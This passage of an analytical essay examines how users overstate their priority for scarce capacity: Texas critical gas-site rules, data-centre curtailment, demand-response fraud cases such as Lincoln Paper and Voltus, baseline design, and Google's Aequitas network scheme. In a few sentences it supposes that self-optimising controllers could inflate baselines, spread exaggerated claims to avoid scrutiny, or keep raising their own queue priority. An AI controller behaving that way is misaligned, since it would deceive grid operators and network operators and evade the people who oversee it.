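The utilities also criticised the opt-out form. An owner could leave the critical list by paying $150 and asserting that its site was not prepared to operate in a weather emergency, which made it easy for an important site to leave. Senate Bill 3 required some gas sites to prepare for winter and accept inspections, so an owner might have preferred its site to look unimportant. The owner of a well-prepared but unimportant well, meanwhile, could not honestly use the form. The utilities wanted a senior officer to swear to the statement, and they wanted owners to also be able to leave on the ground that a site was not critical.

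The gas industry also opposed listing every gas site as critical. When the Railroad Commission adopted its final rule, the Texas Oil & Gas Association welcomed it in *New RRC Rules Will Ensure Essential Assets are Designated Critical*. The association argued that keeping power on at every gas site would be dangerous because it would divert electricity that others might need more. It called mapping the most crucial part of the process and warned that no amount of winter preparation would help a site without electricity.

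TXOGA also wanted power stations to buy firm contracts, which commit suppliers to deliver gas even when it is scarce. Its members would profit from selling them, but some evidence supports the proposal. FERC and NERC found that only 29% of the gas-fired units that failed or cut output for lack of fuel in 2021 had firm contracts for both the gas and its transport. They added that such contracts did not guarantee that a unit would keep running.

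By March 2025, the rule relied much more on measurements. Under the Railroad Commission of Texas' *Critical Designation of Natural Gas Infrastructure*, a gas well is critical if it produces more than 250,000 cubic feet a day, averaged over its six latest monthly reports. For gas that comes up with oil, the threshold is 500,000 cubic feet a day per lease. Processing plants, pipelines, storage sites and waste-water disposal sites are critical whatever their size.

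A well at the 250,000 threshold could fuel about 1.4 MW of generation, assuming that all its gas goes to a power station that turns 45% of the energy into electricity. This suggests measuring a gas site's criticality by how many megawatts the grid gets back for each megawatt it supplies to the site. The rule applies a similar test only to projects that inject fluids underground to extract more oil, excluding those that use more energy as electricity than they produce as gas. California had no such common unit for comparing users such as a dental clinic and a foundry.

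The rule also changed what owners have to prove. A small site can become critical only if its owner shows, with objective evidence, that a designated site needs it to operate. Owners also need evidence to take a site off the list, for example that it uses all its gas itself or sells it all outside Texas. Being unprepared is no longer a listed reason for leaving, and owners cannot apply to remove a site that is on the supply-chain map. Owners must now file twice a year and may face penalties if they don't, whereas before 2021 a site stayed off the list if its owner filed nothing.

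The Texas rule, unlike California's, does not limit how much load can be designated critical, so utilities still have to choose among critical sites. In its *Guidance Document for Power Delivery and Restoration During Energy Emergencies*, the Public Utility Commission of Texas suggests priority tiers much like those the utilities had proposed. The top tier includes pipelines that feed power stations directly and wells that produce at least 5 million cubic feet a day, enough to fuel about 28 MW of generation. The tiers are not binding, and even a site in the top tier has no guarantee of uninterrupted power.

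A well's automated controller could keep such a ranking up to date by reporting its output and remaining backup power every few minutes. It would not normally have data on which power station burns the well's gas, or whether that station has another supplier. The operator can therefore rely on the controller for facts about its own site, but needs the map to work out how critical the site is.

Critical status can also cost an owner income, because a site that has to stay on cannot be paid for agreeing to switch off. FERC and NERC recommended barring critical gas sites from demand response, in which the grid pays users to consume less. A 2025 bill by Guillen, *H.B. No. 5224*, proposed making some sites critical only in certain seasons so that they could take part in demand response.

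### Data centres that have to switch off

Senate Bill 6, signed in 2025, requires data centres and other large non-critical users on ERCOT's transmission grid to accept cuts during load shedding, Utility Dive reported. The requirement covers users who take power at transmission voltage and connected after 31 December 2025, according to the law firm Butler Snow's *Texas Legislature Adopts New Law Regarding Large Load Interconnection and Operation*. The law also created a voluntary programme in which users of 75 MW or more can offer to reduce their consumption or switch to backup generators.

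Letting owners claim an exemption from power cuts gives them a reason to overstate their needs, and it leaves out those who never apply. Under a duty to curtail, the law instead defines a class of users who must give up power, and users don't have to describe their needs to be included. The operator can check at the meter whether they have cut their load.

A duty to cut load can also make better use of what the user knows. Suppose the utility orders a 300 MW data centre to drop 100 MW. The data centre's controller can pause the training of an AI model and keep a hospital's records online, without convincing the grid operator that the records matter. The owner bears much of the harm from a bad choice, so it has reason to choose carefully. This works less well if the people who would suffer are customers whose needs the owner does not know.

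Data centres can still overclaim critical status, because the duty applies only to non-critical users. A data centre that runs emergency-call software may deserve that status, but another could seek it for its whole load because of one important program. Separate meters or separately switched circuits would let the utility protect only the important part. The connection date is much harder to manipulate, but a data centre connected in December 2025 escapes a duty that an identical one connected a month later must meet.

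In July 2026, the Public Utility Commission decided its first case on a data centre next to an existing power source, a wind farm. A data centre in this position can take power directly from the generator, which leaves less for everyone else. According to White & Case's *PUCT affirms curtailment authority over co-located data centers* (2026), the commission's order allows emergency cuts to the data centre's power that exceed the generator's capacity. For example, a 300 MW data centre beside a 200 MW wind farm could have to cut more than 200 MW. The order also requires the data centre to cut its use rapidly in an emergency and limits its participation in paid demand response, as Wilden reported in *Texas approves AI data center co-location next to wind farm* (2026).

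Speed matters because an operator may have only minutes to act. In the early hours of 15 February 2021, ERCOT's staff had nine minutes to stop the disconnection of about 17,000 MW of generation, whose loss could have blacked out the whole grid. In that situation, operators can use a controller that obeys a signal within seconds, but not one that first negotiates over its priority, even if its claim is true.

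### PJM's offer to new data centres

In July 2026, the board of PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states and Washington, D.C., proposed a curtailment plan and an auction to buy more generating capacity, according to Howland's *PJM board proposes backstop capacity auction, data center curtailment plans* (2026). The plan would let a new data centre connect without bringing new power supply in exchange for agreeing to lose power first when the grid ran short, as Marcellus Drilling News explained in *Strike Two* (2026).

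Under an offer like this, an owner who says that its data centre can never stop has to bring new supply, while an owner whose work can wait can avoid that expense by accepting the cuts. The operator learns something about how important each owner's work is without having to ask. But the choice also depends on what each owner can afford, so a rich company may pay to protect unimportant work, and a poorer one may accept cuts that do real harm.

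FERC rejected most of PJM's plan in October, finding that it intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*, 2026). State authority was less of an obstacle for Texas because its duty comes from state law. In November, PJM filed a new proposal to study requests from large users and power stations together in a single one-year review (Howland, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*, 2026).

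### Requests made years before a shortage

Data centres also claim capacity when they ask to connect to the grid, long before any emergency. A developer who is undecided on a site can request power in several places and build in only one. Each request may look genuine to the utility, much as one user with two controllers can look like two users. Senate Bill 6 therefore requires developers to disclose any similar project in Texas that might replace the one under study. Butler Snow noted that they must also pay $100,000 towards the study, which is only $200 per megawatt for a 500 MW data centre.

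By August 2026, ERCOT's interconnection queue had reached 474,000 MW, nearly seven times the grid's record winter demand, set in February 2021. The governor paused new data centre connections while the state audited the queue. In September, the Public Utility Commission adopted connection standards but dropped a non-refundable fee proposed in March, as DiGangi reported in *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection* (2026). The fee would have made speculative requests more expensive, but it would also have charged honest developers whose projects later failed.

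PJM's planned purchase of generating capacity, initially 6,800 MW, depended on similar forecasts. After utilities lowered their forecasts for large users, analysts at the bank Jefferies said the purchase could be as small as 630 MW, according to Howland's *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (2026). Developers may have exaggerated their demand or cancelled real projects. Either way, a purchase based on the earlier forecasts could have been more than ten times as large as needed.

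## Demand response: inflated baselines and capacity that did not exist

Texas orders some data centres to cut their load in an emergency, whereas demand response pays users to do so. The operator pays for the difference between the power a user would have used and the power it did use, so users have a reason to overstate what they would have used rather than the harm an outage would do.

In a simple scheme, the payment for one hour is

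$$\text{payment} = \pi \,(B - q),$$

where $\pi$ is the price per megawatt-hour (MWh), $q$ is the user's metered consumption, and $B$ is its baseline, the consumption that the operator assumes it would have had without demand response. If the baseline is 19 MW, the meter shows 16 MW and the price is $100, the user earns $300.

The operator can meter $q$ but cannot observe $B$, which is what the user would have consumed without the demand-response event. Operators usually estimate $B$ from the user's past consumption, which the user controls. Raising $B$ by 1 MW earns the user as much as lowering $q$ by 1 MW, and it may be much easier. A baseline is therefore a claim about need, even when the user makes it by running equipment rather than filling in a form.

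### A paper mill turns down its generator

In July 2007, Lincoln Paper and Tissue, a mill in Maine with about 400 employees, joined a demand response programme run by ISO New England, the region's grid operator. FERC's *Order Assessing Civil Penalty* (2013) describes in detail what followed. The mill used about 20 MW day and night, normally buying about 16 MW from the grid and generating the rest itself.

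ISO New England set a new user's baseline by averaging its grid use over its first five business days. The programme ran from 7 a.m. to 6 p.m. Shortly before 7 a.m. on each of those days, Lincoln turned its generator down by 3 MW and bought 19 MW from the grid instead of 16, then turned the generator back up at 6 p.m. After the fifth day it ran the generator normally again, and ISO New England's formula then showed a reduction of about 3 MW.

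ISO New England updated the baseline daily with new meter readings, which should have brought it back down, but the update skipped any day on which ISO New England had accepted the user's offer to cut its load. Lincoln twice checked this rule with Constellation, the company that had enrolled it, and then offered a reduction on almost every working day at $50 per MWh, the lowest price allowed. The market price was nearly always higher, so ISO New England accepted. Over six months the baseline fell only from 19.39 to 17.73 MW, and only because offers failed on seven days, five of them because Lincoln missed the deadline.

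The replacement power cost Lincoln about $10,000, or roughly $61 for each of the 165 MWh. Afterwards, 3 MW over 11 hours was worth $1,650 a day at the minimum price. Lincoln kept 85% of the payments and Constellation the rest, so even at that price the mill would have recovered its outlay within eight days. By February 2008 it had received $379,016, about 38 times what it had spent. A false claim in this programme cost the user money, unlike one made by ticking a box, but Lincoln had to buy replacement power for only five days to collect payments for six months.

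### Lincoln's defence

Lincoln did not dispute that it had turned the generator down. It argued that nobody had told it how to set a baseline with a generator on site, and that no rule prohibited what it had done. Constellation and ISO New England could both see its meter data, and neither had objected. Lincoln also called the generator unreliable and said a baseline without it fairly forecast the mill's future needs.

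The mill argued that its generator was "pre-existing" demand response. It said that running the generator had always reduced its demand on the grid by about 3 MW, and that it had switched the generator off to show what its demand would be without it.

FERC rejected all of these arguments. To set a proper baseline, the mill only had to operate as usual, and fraud is illegal even if no rule describes it in advance. Lincoln had relied on the generator before, during and after the five days, and FERC found no document from the time that mentioned worries about its reliability. Lincoln also could not be paid for pre-existing demand response, because the programme paid for reductions and Lincoln had not reduced anything. This last answer seems to me only partly right economically, since power from a mill's generator relieves the grid whether the generator is old or new.

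The grid already had that relief, though, and paying for it again bought nothing extra.

Lincoln also pointed out that more than a third of the money was for hours when its grid use had dropped by more than the disputed 3 MW. FERC's enforcement staff replied that the mill had never changed its routine in response to the programme. If the staff were right, Lincoln would have earned a good deal of money from ordinary changes in its grid use even without an inflated baseline.

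FERC imposed a $5 million penalty and ordered Lincoln to repay the $379,016. Lincoln did not pay, and FERC sued in December 2013. The mill filed for bankruptcy in 2015 while the case was still in court. Under FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2016), Lincoln admitted the facts but neither admitted nor denied fraud. It accepted both sums as claims in its bankruptcy, with the penalty ranking behind other creditors' claims, and nobody knew at the time how much FERC would collect.

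A larger mill, Rumford Paper, had used the same scheme in the same programme on a consultant's advice. According to FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013), Rumford expected to spend $120,000 on extra power and received $2.84 million. Its managers repeatedly asked whether the plan was proper, and the consultant assured them it was. Rumford agreed to a $10 million penalty, but it too was bankrupt, and FERC settled for repayment of the $2.84 million plus $200,000. By the deterrence condition from the first section, a $10 million penalty makes this scheme unprofitable if the chance of getting caught is at least 22%, but with a $200,000 penalty the chance has to be at least 93%.

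FERC's rule against manipulation requires proof that the user acted knowingly or at least recklessly. The evidence against Lincoln included its questions about freezing the baseline and the $10,000 it spent for no other apparent purpose. A controller that learns by trial and error to maximise its owner's income could arrive at the same pattern without anyone asking such questions. The grid would lose just as much, but FERC would probably find it harder to prove a violation, unless it could show that the owner was reckless to let the software run unsupervised.

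### Customers who did not know they had signed up

Unlike Lincoln, which had a mill, Ketchup Caddy sold demand response from factories and other sites whose owners had never heard of the arrangement. Philip Mango had created the company to sell a car accessory. FERC's *Order Assessing Civil Penalties* (2024) explains how the company got into the market of MISO, the grid operator for much of the Midwest.

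MISO holds a yearly auction for capacity. Demand response sellers whose offers succeed receive weekly payments for standing ready to cut load in an emergency, whether or not one occurs. Mango's business partner, a programmer, wrote a tool that collected customer data from the website of Ameren Illinois, a utility. Ketchup Caddy then registered those customers without contacting them and kept all the money.

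MISO wanted proof that each customer could cut its load, but at first it accepted a "mock test" in place of a real one. The partner searched the data for an hour or two when a customer's consumption had happened to drop, and graphed it. Almost any business has such hours, for example when a shift ends, so the graph did not prove that the customer would reduce consumption on request. Mango admitted knowing that these customers would not respond.

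Ketchup Caddy sold 211.1 MW in the 2019 auction, 303.2 MW in 2020 and 372.3 MW in 2021. MISO rejected some registrations because another company had already enrolled the same customers, but it approved many others. MISO learned of the scheme from an anonymous tip to its hotline and removed the company in October 2021.

The two partners made just over $500,000 each. MISO's market monitor reran the auctions without the false capacity and found that other suppliers would have earned another $17.6 million from higher prices, about 17 times the partners' combined profit. Some of those suppliers might have been able to deliver in an emergency.

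No emergency exposed Ketchup Caddy. Paying for reserves has this weakness in general, because operators rarely call on emergency capacity and most sellers can go for years without having to deliver any. Suppose a seller collects $100,000 a year for capacity it doesn't have, and the operator calls on it in one year out of twenty. If a failed call is the only way to get caught, the deterrence condition requires a penalty of $1.9 million on top of repaying the $100,000. The failed call would also come when the operator was short of power and counting on the missing megawatts.

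### Making sure that the call never comes

Voltus, a much larger company in the same market, had real customers as well as unwitting ones. In FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2025), Voltus agreed to repay $7.1 million and pay a $10.9 million penalty, and its former chief executive, Gregg Dixon, agreed to pay $1 million. Voltus and Dixon accepted FERC's account of the facts but neither admitted nor denied the violations.

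Voltus registered some sites without a contract and others for more than their owners had promised. One customer's contract estimated a reduction of 7.5 MW, but Voltus registered and sold 21 MW. Voltus also registered a site whose owner had said it could not reduce its power use at all, and re-registered another months after it had closed for good. In the year from June 2018, 49% of the capacity Voltus sold either had no contract behind it or exceeded the contracted amount.

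Voltus also reduced the risk that MISO would call on these sites by generally listing its capacity as unavailable. It could do this partly because it had registered many of the same sites in a second emergency programme. MISO told sellers enrolled in both to reduce the availability they reported in the first, and Voltus could then offer zero megawatts in the second. Its staff discussed how this would "ensure" that MISO never dispatched the uncontracted capacity.

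When an employee suggested registering 131 MW for a site that had agreed to 10 MW, Dixon said to hold off because such a large site would prompt phone calls. If an operator investigates only the largest or strangest claims, sellers learn to spread their exaggeration over many small ones, and software could do this more thoroughly than a sales team.

Voltus said it had planned to replace the uncontracted sites with new customers before each year began. This explanation has some support, since MISO had allowed it to make replacements, and for the year from June 2019 Voltus replaced 46% of those sites' capacity. Airlines rely on a similar forecast when they overbook. But Voltus never told MISO that the sites it was replacing had no contracts, and a MISO employee had confirmed in 2016 that Voltus would not have to show any contracts. Since October 2021, companies like Voltus have had to upload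 the signature pages of their customer contracts.

### The American Efficient case

The largest case concerns light bulbs and household appliances. PJM and MISO paid for energy efficiency projects in their capacity markets on the theory that an efficient appliance permanently lowers demand. American Efficient, a North Carolina company, paid manufacturers and retailers for data on their sales of such products and sold the energy savings from those products to the grid operators. The Troutman Energy Report explains that the company installed nothing itself and had no contracts with the people who bought the products.

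PJM paid American Efficient about $466 million over more than ten years, and MISO paid it $15.5 million before disqualifying it in 2021. In April 2026 FERC ordered the company and its affiliates to repay about $410 million and pay a $722 million penalty. FERC found that the company did not own or control the savings it sold, and that it had misled both operators.

Calling on this capacity would not have exposed the problem. An efficient light bulb cannot cut its use further in an emergency, so its saving exists only in comparison with the bulb the customer would otherwise have bought. That other bulb is the baseline, and the operators would have had to guess it for millions of purchases. During a severe winter storm in 2022, PJM even paid American Efficient a $26.9 million bonus for delivering more than it had promised. In a concurring statement, FERC's chairman objected that the money should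 have gone to generators that actually had delivered more than they promised (Swett, 2026).

American Efficient disputes the findings. It argues that its agreements with manufacturers and retailers gave it the right to sell the savings, and a spokesperson told Inside Climate News that FERC's enforcement office was changing the rules after the fact. The first argument has some support. Ari Peskoe, an energy law scholar at Harvard, wrote that the company's contract with PJM did not require it to prove a connection to the retail customer, INDY Week reported. But Peskoe also criticized the company, and thought its plan began to fail when it claimed that its payments to retailers had increased sales of efficient appliances.

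The company has also challenged FERC's procedure, arguing that it violates the constitutional right to a jury trial. In November 2025, a federal judge refused to halt the case, as Bloomberg Law's *FERC Can Continue Penalties Proceeding Against Energy Company* (2025) reported. The judge reasoned that a company can have a court decide the facts afresh before it has to pay, according to the Troutman Energy Report.

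American Efficient filed for bankruptcy in July 2026, three months after the penalty. Law360's *NC Energy Efficiency Aggregator Hits Ch. 11 After $1B Penalty* put its estimated liabilities at $1 billion to $10 billion. In November 2026, FERC's *All Civil Penalty Actions 2025* still listed the company's penalty as pending, along with those against Ketchup Caddy and Mango.

### Baselines that are harder to inflate

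ISO New England's first remedy was to raise the minimum offer from $50 to $121 in February 2008. Offers were then accepted less often, so the baseline updated more often. A more direct change would be a rolling baseline that counts every day, including those with accepted offers. If each new day had a weight of 10%, Lincoln's extra 3 MW would shrink to 2.7 MW after one day and to about half after a week. Over time the mill would still be paid for 330 MWh of false reductions. At $50 per MWh, its share would be about $14,000, far less than $379,016 but still more than the $10,000 it spent.

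The same change would also hurt honest users. If a mill really cut its grid use from 19 to 16 MW every day, its baseline would fall towards 16 MW at the same rate, and its payments would disappear too. The operator had good reason to skip those days, because a user that keeps cutting its load has the same meter readings as one that never had the load.

Many baselines also include a same-day adjustment. If a cold store uses 20% more power than usual on the morning of an event, the operator raises its afternoon baseline by 20%. This is fairer on hot days, but a cold store that knows about the event can run its compressors harder in the morning. That raises its baseline and also cools its rooms further, which makes it easier to switch the compressors off in the afternoon. A controller could find this strategy just by optimising its schedule. The operator can base the adjustment on the hours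 before it announces the event, although a controller with a good weather forecast may predict that one is coming.

An operator can use a control group to set a baseline that an individual user can barely influence. It picks some users at random, doesn't ask them to cut consumption, and uses their average to estimate what the others would have used. If 100 water heaters left alone average 1.0 kilowatt and 900 that were asked to cut average 0.6, the reduction is about 0.4 kilowatts per heater, or 360 in total. A company that controls all 1,000 heaters can still inflate the baseline by turning up the 100 that the operator left alone. The method also doesn't work for a paper mill, because there is no group of similar mills to compare it with.

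Another option is to avoid baselines during the emergency. MISO lets a user promise to reduce its consumption to a fixed level, such as 10 MW, which the operator can check with a meter alone. The operator still needs a baseline to decide what the promise is worth, because a factory that has already closed can promise to use nothing and keep that promise without reducing its consumption.

### Real tests and bigger penalties

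A test that required users to actually cut their load would have stopped Ketchup Caddy, whose customers did not know they were supposed to respond. It would have been less useful against Lincoln, because the mill could have turned its generator down before the test and up again during it, and the meter would have shown a real drop. Honest users also lose production during tests. If the user chooses the date, the test shows only that it can respond when it is ready.

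From March 2019, MISO's rules required sellers either to run a real test or to accept a higher penalty if they failed to deliver. A seller with no real capacity will accept the higher penalty if it expects not to be called on, and a reliable factory may do the same to avoid interrupting its work, so the operator can learn little from the choice. Ketchup Caddy sold more capacity in 2020 and 2021 than in 2019.

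In October 2026 FERC approved tougher MISO penalties for electricity users that fail to deliver promised cuts in demand. Howland (2026), in *FERC approves tougher MISO penalties for nonperforming demand-side resources*, reported that two FERC members wanted the parties to watch whether the rules would drive out users that perform well. The concern is reasonable because a factory that planned honestly but has an unreliable switch faces the same penalty as one that committed fraud.

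A penalty also works only if the seller can pay it. Lincoln, Rumford and American Efficient all went bankrupt. To enter the market, Ketchup Caddy had to provide a bank guarantee of about $229,000, less than 1% of the $25 million penalty FERC later imposed. Larger guarantees would help, but they would keep out small companies with real customers.

### Asking users for their baseline and calling them at random

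Muthirayan, Kalathil, Poolla and Varaiya (2020), in *Mechanism Design for Demand Response Programs*, propose letting users report their own baselines. The aggregator, a company that recruits users and sells their combined reductions, calls on only some users in each event, and users cannot know in advance whether they will be called. If the aggregator calls a user, it pays for reductions below the reported baseline. If it does not, the user pays a penalty for consuming less than reported.

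Suppose a cold store normally uses 5 MW and can get by on 3. The reward is $400 per MWh, the penalty is $100 per MWh, and an event lasts one hour. If the store reports 5 MW, it earns $800 when called and pays nothing otherwise. If it reports 6 MW, it earns $1,200 when called, but when not called it uses 1 MW less than it reported and pays $100. With a 10% chance of a call, overreporting gains the store $400 a tenth of the time and loses it $100 the rest, an average loss of $50. Reporting 4 MW would cost the store $400 whenever it was called and save it nothing otherwise, so it does best to report the true 5 MW.

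More generally, let $\alpha$ be the probability of a call, $r$ the reward and $s$ the penalty. Overstating the baseline by 1 MW does not pay when

$$\alpha r \le (1-\alpha)\,s, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad \alpha \le \frac{s}{r+s}.$$

In the example, the limit is 20%. Under the full scheme, users also report how much their power is worth to them, so that the aggregator can choose those who value it least. Muthirayan and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, each user does best by reporting both truthfully, whatever the others do.

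Raising the penalty allows more frequent calls only up to a point, because a user can avoid the penalty by wasting power. If the cold store has reported 6 MW and no call comes, it can run an extra 1 MW of equipment it doesn't need. If electricity costs $100 per MWh, the lie costs the store at most that much, however high the penalty. A mill like Lincoln could avoid the penalty without wasting power by turning its generator down on days without a call, at a cost of about $61 per MWh. With a reward of $400, the limit on $\alpha$ would then fall to about 13%.

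The low limit means the aggregator needs many more users than it calls. To get 100 MW from stores that can each give up 2 MW, it must call 50, and if each store has a 10% chance of being called, it must recruit 500. In a severe shortage it may want to call all 500, and users who expect this have a reason to inflate their reports. The aggregator can lower the average chance of a call by also holding users to their reports on ordinary days chosen at random. Forecasting for those days would be tedious for a factory manager but easy for a controller, which can send a new forecast every hour.

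The user also has to know its own needs. Suppose a pumping station will need either 4 or 6 MW, depending on rain, and has to report before it knows which. With the same prices, its best report is 4 MW if the chance of a call is 10% and 6 MW if the chance is 12%. Reporting its average need of 5 MW is never best, so the aggregator would misjudge the station's demand even though its operator did not intend to deceive anyone. A later reporting deadline would reduce this error, provided the aggregator still had time to choose whom to call.

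## Google's data centres: when every program asks for the fast queue

Lincoln and Ketchup Caddy made money by deceiving a grid operator. The programs in Google's data centres all belonged to the same company, yet they overstated their priority for years without any fraud.

A large online service consists of many programs running on many machines. When one program needs data or work from another, it sends a remote procedure call, a request to run some code on the other machine and return the result. A single user task may depend on hundreds of these calls. *Aequitas* (Zhang, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) reports that these calls made up over 95% of application traffic in Google's data centres in 2021, and that about three quarters of that traffic went to or from storage.

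Google doesn't build enough network capacity for every program's peak, because most of it would sit idle. Load sometimes reaches eight times the average, and then calls have to wait. Google's programs sort their calls into three priority classes. Performance-critical calls, such as a user's query, have strict limits on delay. Non-critical calls, such as large reads from storage, mainly need a steady flow. Best-effort calls, such as backups, only have to finish eventually.

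The network has classes of its own. A quality-of-service class, or QoS class, is a label on network traffic that decides which queue it joins at each switch. Google's switches use weighted fair queuing, in which each queue gets a share of the link in proportion to its weight. If class $i$ has weight $w_i$ and the link carries $r$, the class is sure of at least

$$g_i = \frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j}\, r.$$

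With weights of 8, 4 and 1 on a link of 100 gigabits per second (Gb/s), the three queues get about 62, 31 and 8 Gb/s when all of them are full. If one queue needs less, the others share what it leaves unused. Under the simpler rule of strict priority, the top queue always goes first, so a flood of wrongly labelled traffic could block all other traffic.

### The race to the top

Developers usually chose one QoS class for an entire application. When Zhang and colleagues surveyed the traffic before introducing their system, Aequitas, they found that 17.3% of performance-critical calls did not use the top class, while 54.5% of best-effort calls used a higher class than necessary. In their chart, however, the shares of best-effort calls in the top class (44.0%) and the middle class (9.5%) add up to 53.5%.

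The same coarse setting can cause both errors. If an application handles users' queries by day and backups by night, a single class will be too high for the backups or too low for the queries. *Learnings from Deploying Network QoS Alignment to Application Priorities for Storage Services* (Buckley, Pazhooheshy and colleagues, 2025) reports that most jobs in three storage systems used only one priority, but the few that mixed priorities were much larger and produced most of the traffic.

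Overloads then pushed the classes upwards. After each one, developers whose applications had missed their latency targets asked for a higher class, and they often got it. Zhang and colleagues call this a race to the top. Each upgrade put more traffic in the upper queues, which made the next overload worse for everyone already there, and no similar pressure moved traffic back down. Before Aequitas, one storage system had too much traffic in a higher class, relative to the weights, in 97% of the clusters where it ran. (A cluster is a group of machines on a shared local network.)

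The developers had little reason to think they were doing anything wrong. They could see that their own calls were slow, but they usually chose a class without considering the overall mix. One large customer of the storage systems admitted that it had arrived at its settings by trial and error. Narang, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) say in *Bring Your Own Objective* that classes are hard to assign in data centres generally because "every team believes its traffic is critical". Penalties for lying would not have helped much, since these teams mostly believed their claims.

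The race to the fast queue took years at Google because people had to request each upgrade. An automated controller that can set its own class, and that its owner has tuned for speed, could raise its class after every slow call and never have a reason to lower it.

### When the lower class is faster

A higher class is only faster if it isn't too full. Buckley and colleagues work out when a user would do better by moving some traffic down. Let the upper class have weight $w_0$ and total load $\lambda_0$, of which $\beta_0$ belongs to the user, and let $w_1$, $\lambda_1$ and $\beta_1$ be the same quantities for the lower class. Moving a small amount $\varepsilon$ from the upper class to the lower one gets the user more service if

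$$w_1\,\frac{\lambda_1-\beta_1}{\lambda_1(\lambda_1+\varepsilon)} \;>\; w_0\,\frac{\lambda_0-\beta_0}{\lambda_0(\lambda_0-\varepsilon)}.$$

(The paper prints $\lambda_0+\varepsilon$ on the right, but its own derivation leads to $\lambda_0-\varepsilon$. For a small $\varepsilon$ the difference hardly matters.)

For a user with only a little traffic in either class, the condition is roughly $w_1/\lambda_1 > w_0/\lambda_0$, which compares service per unit of load. If the weights are 4 and 1 and the loads are 90 and 10, the upper class offers 4/90, or about 0.044, and the lower class offers 1/10, or 0.1, so the user gets more than twice as much service in the lower class. The formula assumes that both queues are full, and it measures traffic served rather than the delay of any single call.

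Google's engineers saw this happen with a customer that had put all its traffic in the middle class. In one busy cluster, that class carried 10.69 times as much traffic as the lowest class but had only four times the weight. The engineers moved a random half of the customer's best-effort calls to the lowest class. On average, the slowest of the moved calls spent less time in the network than the slowest of those that stayed. After the engineers moved the rest of the best-effort calls, the customer's non-critical calls, which stayed in the middle class, also spent 31% less time in the network.

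If every user knew the loads, the race would stop before the upper class became so full. In the example with weights of 4 and 1, users would move down until the loads were 80 and 20, at which point both classes offer 0.05. But a critical call in the upper class would then get no better service than a backup in the lower one. To give critical calls an advantage, the operator has to keep the upper class's load below the level users would reach on their own.

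### How Aequitas decides which calls to admit

Aequitas has two phases. The first sets each call's QoS class by its priority, so performance-critical calls join the top queue, non-critical calls the middle one and best-effort calls the lowest. The second, a form of admission control, limits how much traffic can enter the top and middle queues.

In the second phase, each sending machine keeps a separate admission probability $p$ for every machine it sends to and for each of the two upper classes. Each $p$ starts at 1. When a program issues a performance-critical call, the machine draws a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is no higher than $p$, the call joins the top queue. Otherwise the machine downgrades the call to the lowest queue and notifies the program.

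Once the call finishes, the machine compares its network latency, adjusted for the size of the call, with a target that the operator has set. It then updates the probability for the class in which the call travelled:

$$p \leftarrow \begin{cases}\min(p+\alpha,\;1) & \text{if the call met the target,}\\ \max(p-\beta s,\;p_{\min}) & \text{if it did not.}\end{cases}$$

Here $s$ is the size of the call in packets. Every late call lowers $p$ at once, but $p$ can rise only once in each waiting period. In most of the simulations, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ were both 0.01. With those values, if $p$ is 0.60 and three one-packet calls arrive late, $p$ falls to 0.57 and needs three increases to recover. The waiting period is 100 times the latency target if 99% of calls must arrive on time, and 1,000 times if 99.9% must. The probability never falls to zero, because the machine would then have no calls in that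 class to measure and could not detect that the overload had ended.

The machines do not need a central coordinator. A machine that sends more top-class calls during an overload also has more late ones, so its probability of admission falls further. Zhang and colleagues simulated two machines sending to a third over 100 Gb/s links. One requested the top class for 40 Gb/s and the other for 80, and each ended up with about 20 Gb/s in that class. When the first machine requested only 10 Gb/s, it got nearly all of it, and the second used the remaining top-class capacity. This is close to the uniform rule, which applies a common cap.

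A downgrade notice means that a program is requesting more than the network can admit. The program can then request the top class only for its most important calls. Zhang and colleagues leave each program to determine how it responds. A badly designed controller might instead label even more of its calls critical to try to get more of them through.

### Results from tests and production

Aequitas made every class faster in a simulation of 33 machines, in which programs requested the top class for 60% of their traffic. The table shows the latency, in microseconds, that only one call in a thousand exceeded.

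| Class | Target | Without Aequitas | With Aequitas |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Top | 15 | 83 | 16 |
| Middle | 25 | 129 | 26 |
| Lowest | none | 543 | 236 |

The lowest class improved even though it received all the downgraded calls. Calls in the upper classes finished sooner, so fewer of them were competing for the link at any moment.

Aequitas admitted about 25.5% of traffic to the top class whether programs requested that class for 40%, 50% or 60% of their traffic. Strict priority, by contrast, missed its latency targets as programs labelled more of their traffic critical. In a test on 20 real machines, programs requested the top class for half of their traffic and Aequitas admitted 22%. The latency of the slowest calls in that class fell to about an eighth of its previous level.

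The evidence from production covers only the first phase. In a sample of 50 clusters, Zhang and colleagues found that matching classes to priorities cut the share of calls in the wrong class from as much as 80% to almost zero. The latency exceeded by one call in a hundred fell by 10% on average, though it got slightly worse in a few clusters. They had no production results yet for the admission probability. Three years later, Buckley and colleagues also covered only the first phase. The published results show that Google gained from correcting the classes, but not how well the cap works among thousands of real programs. Google's own engineers produced most of these results and withheld the actual production latencies as confidential.

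### Persuading teams to accept a lower class

Buckley and colleagues say that by far the hardest part of the deployment was convincing teams to accept a lower class than they had requested. Some teams had good reason to resist, because they had carefully tuned their classes to meet their targets and a downgrade could have made them miss. The engineers began with individual customers and often changed only a random half of a customer's calls, to compare the two halves.

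One of the first customers produced more than half of the traffic in a large, busy cluster. Over 99% of its traffic used the top class, although about 90% was non-critical or best-effort. In the half that the engineers changed, the slowest performance-critical calls became much faster, while the slowest non-critical and best-effort calls spent somewhat longer in the network. The improvement was almost four times the slowdown for best-effort calls and nine times the slowdown for non-critical calls. The customer as a whole probably gained, but a team responsible only for its backups would have had some reason to object.

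After moving a large query service to the new scheme, the engineers switched the scheme off for that service by mistake, then measured latency before and after switching it back on. For the slowest 1% of performance-critical calls, average latency fell by 4%, but the highest value over four days fell by 36%. For non-critical calls, the average rose by 16% and the highest value fell by 69%. The scheme mainly improved the worst periods, which lead teams to request a higher class. The two sets of measurements were a week apart, so changes in traffic may explain part of the difference.

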